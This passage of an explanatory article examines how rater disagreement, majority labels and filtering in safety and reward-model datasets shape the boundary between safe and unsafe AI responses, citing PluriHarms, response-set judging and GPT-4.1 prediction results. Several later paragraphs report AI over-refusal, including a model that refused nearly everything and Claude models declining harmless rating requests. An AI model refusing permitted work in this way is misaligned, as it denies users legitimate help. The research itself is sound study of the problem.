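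|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling to nearly everyone | 98% | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good to some, bad to others | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |
| Usually bad | 16% | 0.1% | −2 | 1 |

A single score would treat the first two responses alike, but a developer might want to block only the second.

Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on four datasets whose raters had often disagreed. With MultiPref data and a three-billion-parameter model, the anchors raised RewardBench accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. Some of the improvement may be due to better labels, since a strong reward model or DeepSeek-V4 judges supplied the anchor labels.

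These anchors don't mark a line between safe and unsafe, because they concern general quality and their boundaries are percentiles of the scores in the dataset. If every response in the dataset were lethal, the method would still label some of them good. To set a line for harm, raters would have to apply labels with fixed meanings, such as "never acceptable" and "acceptable in any context".

### How gradual the line looks to raters

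*PluriHarms* argues that safety datasets contain too many obvious cases, so it builds its own mostly from borderline prompts. Its source was 5,692 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 11 versions of each, ranging from completely benign (0) to unambiguously harmful (1), and other AI models tagged the resulting 62,612 prompts with the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. A search algorithm then selected 150 prompts on varied topics, aiming to take 64% from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 2% from the two extremes.

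The participants' rating scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children across borders. Participants used their own values to rate everything else. They disagreed, for example, about a prompt on which objects academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm.

Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Participants gave higher scores to direct dangers, such as self-harm, crime and harm to children, and lower scores to psychological and social harms. Their own characteristics alone explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers also considered combinations of characteristics. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher scores, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Developers therefore can't use a person's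 background to predict much about where that person draws the line.

Examples of a person's own ratings were more useful. The researchers gave AI models ratings for 100 prompts and tested their predictions on the other 50:

| Method | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier: yes-or-no label | 40.3 |
| WildGuard: probability of harm | 36.4 |
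| GPT-4.1 without any ratings | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with the group's average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with a written profile of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with the person's own ratings | 19.6 |

WildGuard's yes-or-no labels did slightly worse than random guessing, partly because a label counts as either 0 or 100 and so misses every moderate rating. The dataset contains many borderline prompts by design, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests. Still, the same classifier did better when its output was a probability.

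Personal examples reduced GPT-4.1's error by about six points compared with the group's averages. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people weigh harms, but some of it could come from how people use the rating scale. After seeing 100 ratings from someone who rarely goes above 60, a model can predict lower numbers without learning anything about that person's values. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that participants sometimes scored nearly equivalent prompts very differently.

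### When both answers are defensible

A single rater may also think that "safe" and "unsafe" are both reasonable answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. An item may give too little context to tell what someone meant, or the concept being judged, such as "stereotype", may be poorly defined.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Forcing a single answer, like banning ties, hides how raters resolve their uncertainty. Here is an invented example with one ambiguous response, which human raters and two AI judges each evaluate many times:

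| | Only "unsafe" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "safe" is reasonable | Answers "unsafe" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Judge 1 marks the same answers as reasonable that people do, but when both answers seem reasonable, it chooses "unsafe" 80% of the time and people choose it 20% of the time. Judge 2 never marks both answers as reasonable, yet its forced answers match the human ones perfectly, so a developer who compared only forced answers would choose judge 2. Response sets, which record every answer a rater finds reasonable, would include "unsafe" 70% of the time for both people and judge 1, but only 30% of the time for judge 2.

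Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for ambiguity. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31%. These figures assume that the response sets are the correct standard, and the underlying theory also assumes that all raters make careless mistakes at the same rate and resolve ambiguity in the same way.

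For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option works as well as a response set if raters must use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Either format could help with reward-model datasets that have one rater per item, since a forced answer from one person can't show that the item is borderline. However, these experiments evaluated judges and didn't train reward models on response sets.

### What majorities and filtering do to the line

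Developers often replace split votes with the majority's answer or drop the disputed items. Suppose four responses differ gradually in how many raters call them unsafe:

| Share voting "unsafe" | Best-fitting cost with every vote kept | Label after majority vote | Label after dropping close votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | Safe | Safe |
| 40% | −0.4 | Safe | None |
| 60% | 0.4 | Unsafe | None |
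| 90% | 2.2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A majority vote gives an item with 60% agreement the same label as one with 90% agreement, so the network can't learn from the labels that the first was more disputed. The label terms push both scores upward without limit, which turns a gradual slope into a step. Dropping the items with close votes instead leaves a gap in the data, and the remaining labels don't determine where in that gap the step falls. A network that classifies everything in the gap as safe fits those labels as well as one that classifies everything there as unsafe.

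Fang and colleagues' results show how majority labels can make a model overconfident. They measured the average squared error of predicted preference probabilities. With the MultiPref data, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.295 on the PPE-P benchmark, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%, while the one trained on vote shares scored 0.236. But on RewardBench, majority labels gave lower error (0.194 against 0.209) and higher accuracy. Majority labels may do less damage when one response is clearly better.

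A sharper line between safe and unsafe could, in principle, cause both false alarms and missed harms. If 60% of raters object to a harmless question about self-harm research, it gets the same majority label as a request for self-harm instructions. If only 40% notice a lethal error in a medical answer, the majority label is "safe". The expert's verdicts in DICES showed that the labels do miss harms.

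There is less evidence about what happens after training. WildReward showed that correcting a few hundred labels can move the line toward refusing, even on some harmless prompts. Pandit and colleagues found that a heavy fixed penalty kept all the responses they plotted on the safe side of their threshold but also suppressed useful answers near it. The size of the penalty produced that result, not how they handled disagreement.

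Other cases of excessive refusal are even less directly linked to how disagreement between raters is handled. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced all the unsafe answers in part of their training data with a fixed refusal, and the resulting model refused nearly everything. The data for this test contained no disputed labels. In the *PluriHarms* experiments, Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of requests to predict how harmful a person would find a prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%. Predicting a rating is harmless, but nobody has traced these refusals to how Anthropic treated disagreement between raters.

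It is plausible that using majority labels and removing close items cause these failures, but it is unproven, because none of these studies changed only the treatment of disputed items and then counted both kinds of mistake. Researchers could test this directly by training three reward models from the same set of votes, one on every vote, one on majority labels and one with the close items removed. They could then use each to train a language model and measure how often it refused harmless borderline requests and answered dangerous ones. Removing less consistent raters can also move the line between safe and unsafe, as it did in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

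### Should written rules set the line?

Some developers would reply that raters' perceptions shouldn't decide what is safe. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter how many people recognize the danger, and a company can publish a rule, defend it and apply it to everyone. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that scored responses against the company's written safety policy. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff between toxic and acceptable content "a policy determination".

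A clear safety rule can still draw the line in a bad place. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm or break the law, whatever the user's intent. Raters don't have to guess at motives, but they would have to label a realistic lock-picking scene for a novel unsafe, and probably a sleeping-pill dose for a veterinarian too. The researchers leave intent for future work and note that safety systems often block educational questions containing words such as "hacking" or "poison".

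Rules also need people or AI judges to apply them. Dai and colleagues gave crowdworkers 14 defined categories of harm, yet the workers agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time, which was still better than their 61.7% agreement on a single overall preference. Ratings can show the developer which cases are disputed and which parts of a rule people read differently.

A developer can combine rules and votes by learning a scale from the votes and using the rule to set the cutoff. Suppose that, under the rule, allowing a harmful response is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If p is the chance that a response is harmful, the expected loss is 9p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it. These are equal at p = 0.1, so the developer should block any response with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. That cutoff is −2.2 on the cost scale in the previous table. For rudeness, where the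 two mistakes might be equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%, which is zero on the same scale.

A safety cutoff based on the share of "unsafe" votes works only if that share is close to the real chance of harm, so experts would have to label dangers that ordinary raters miss. The model must also be trained on the votes themselves. A response that 10% of raters call unsafe gets the same majority label as one that nobody objects to, so a 10% cutoff isn't reliable for a model trained on majority labels.
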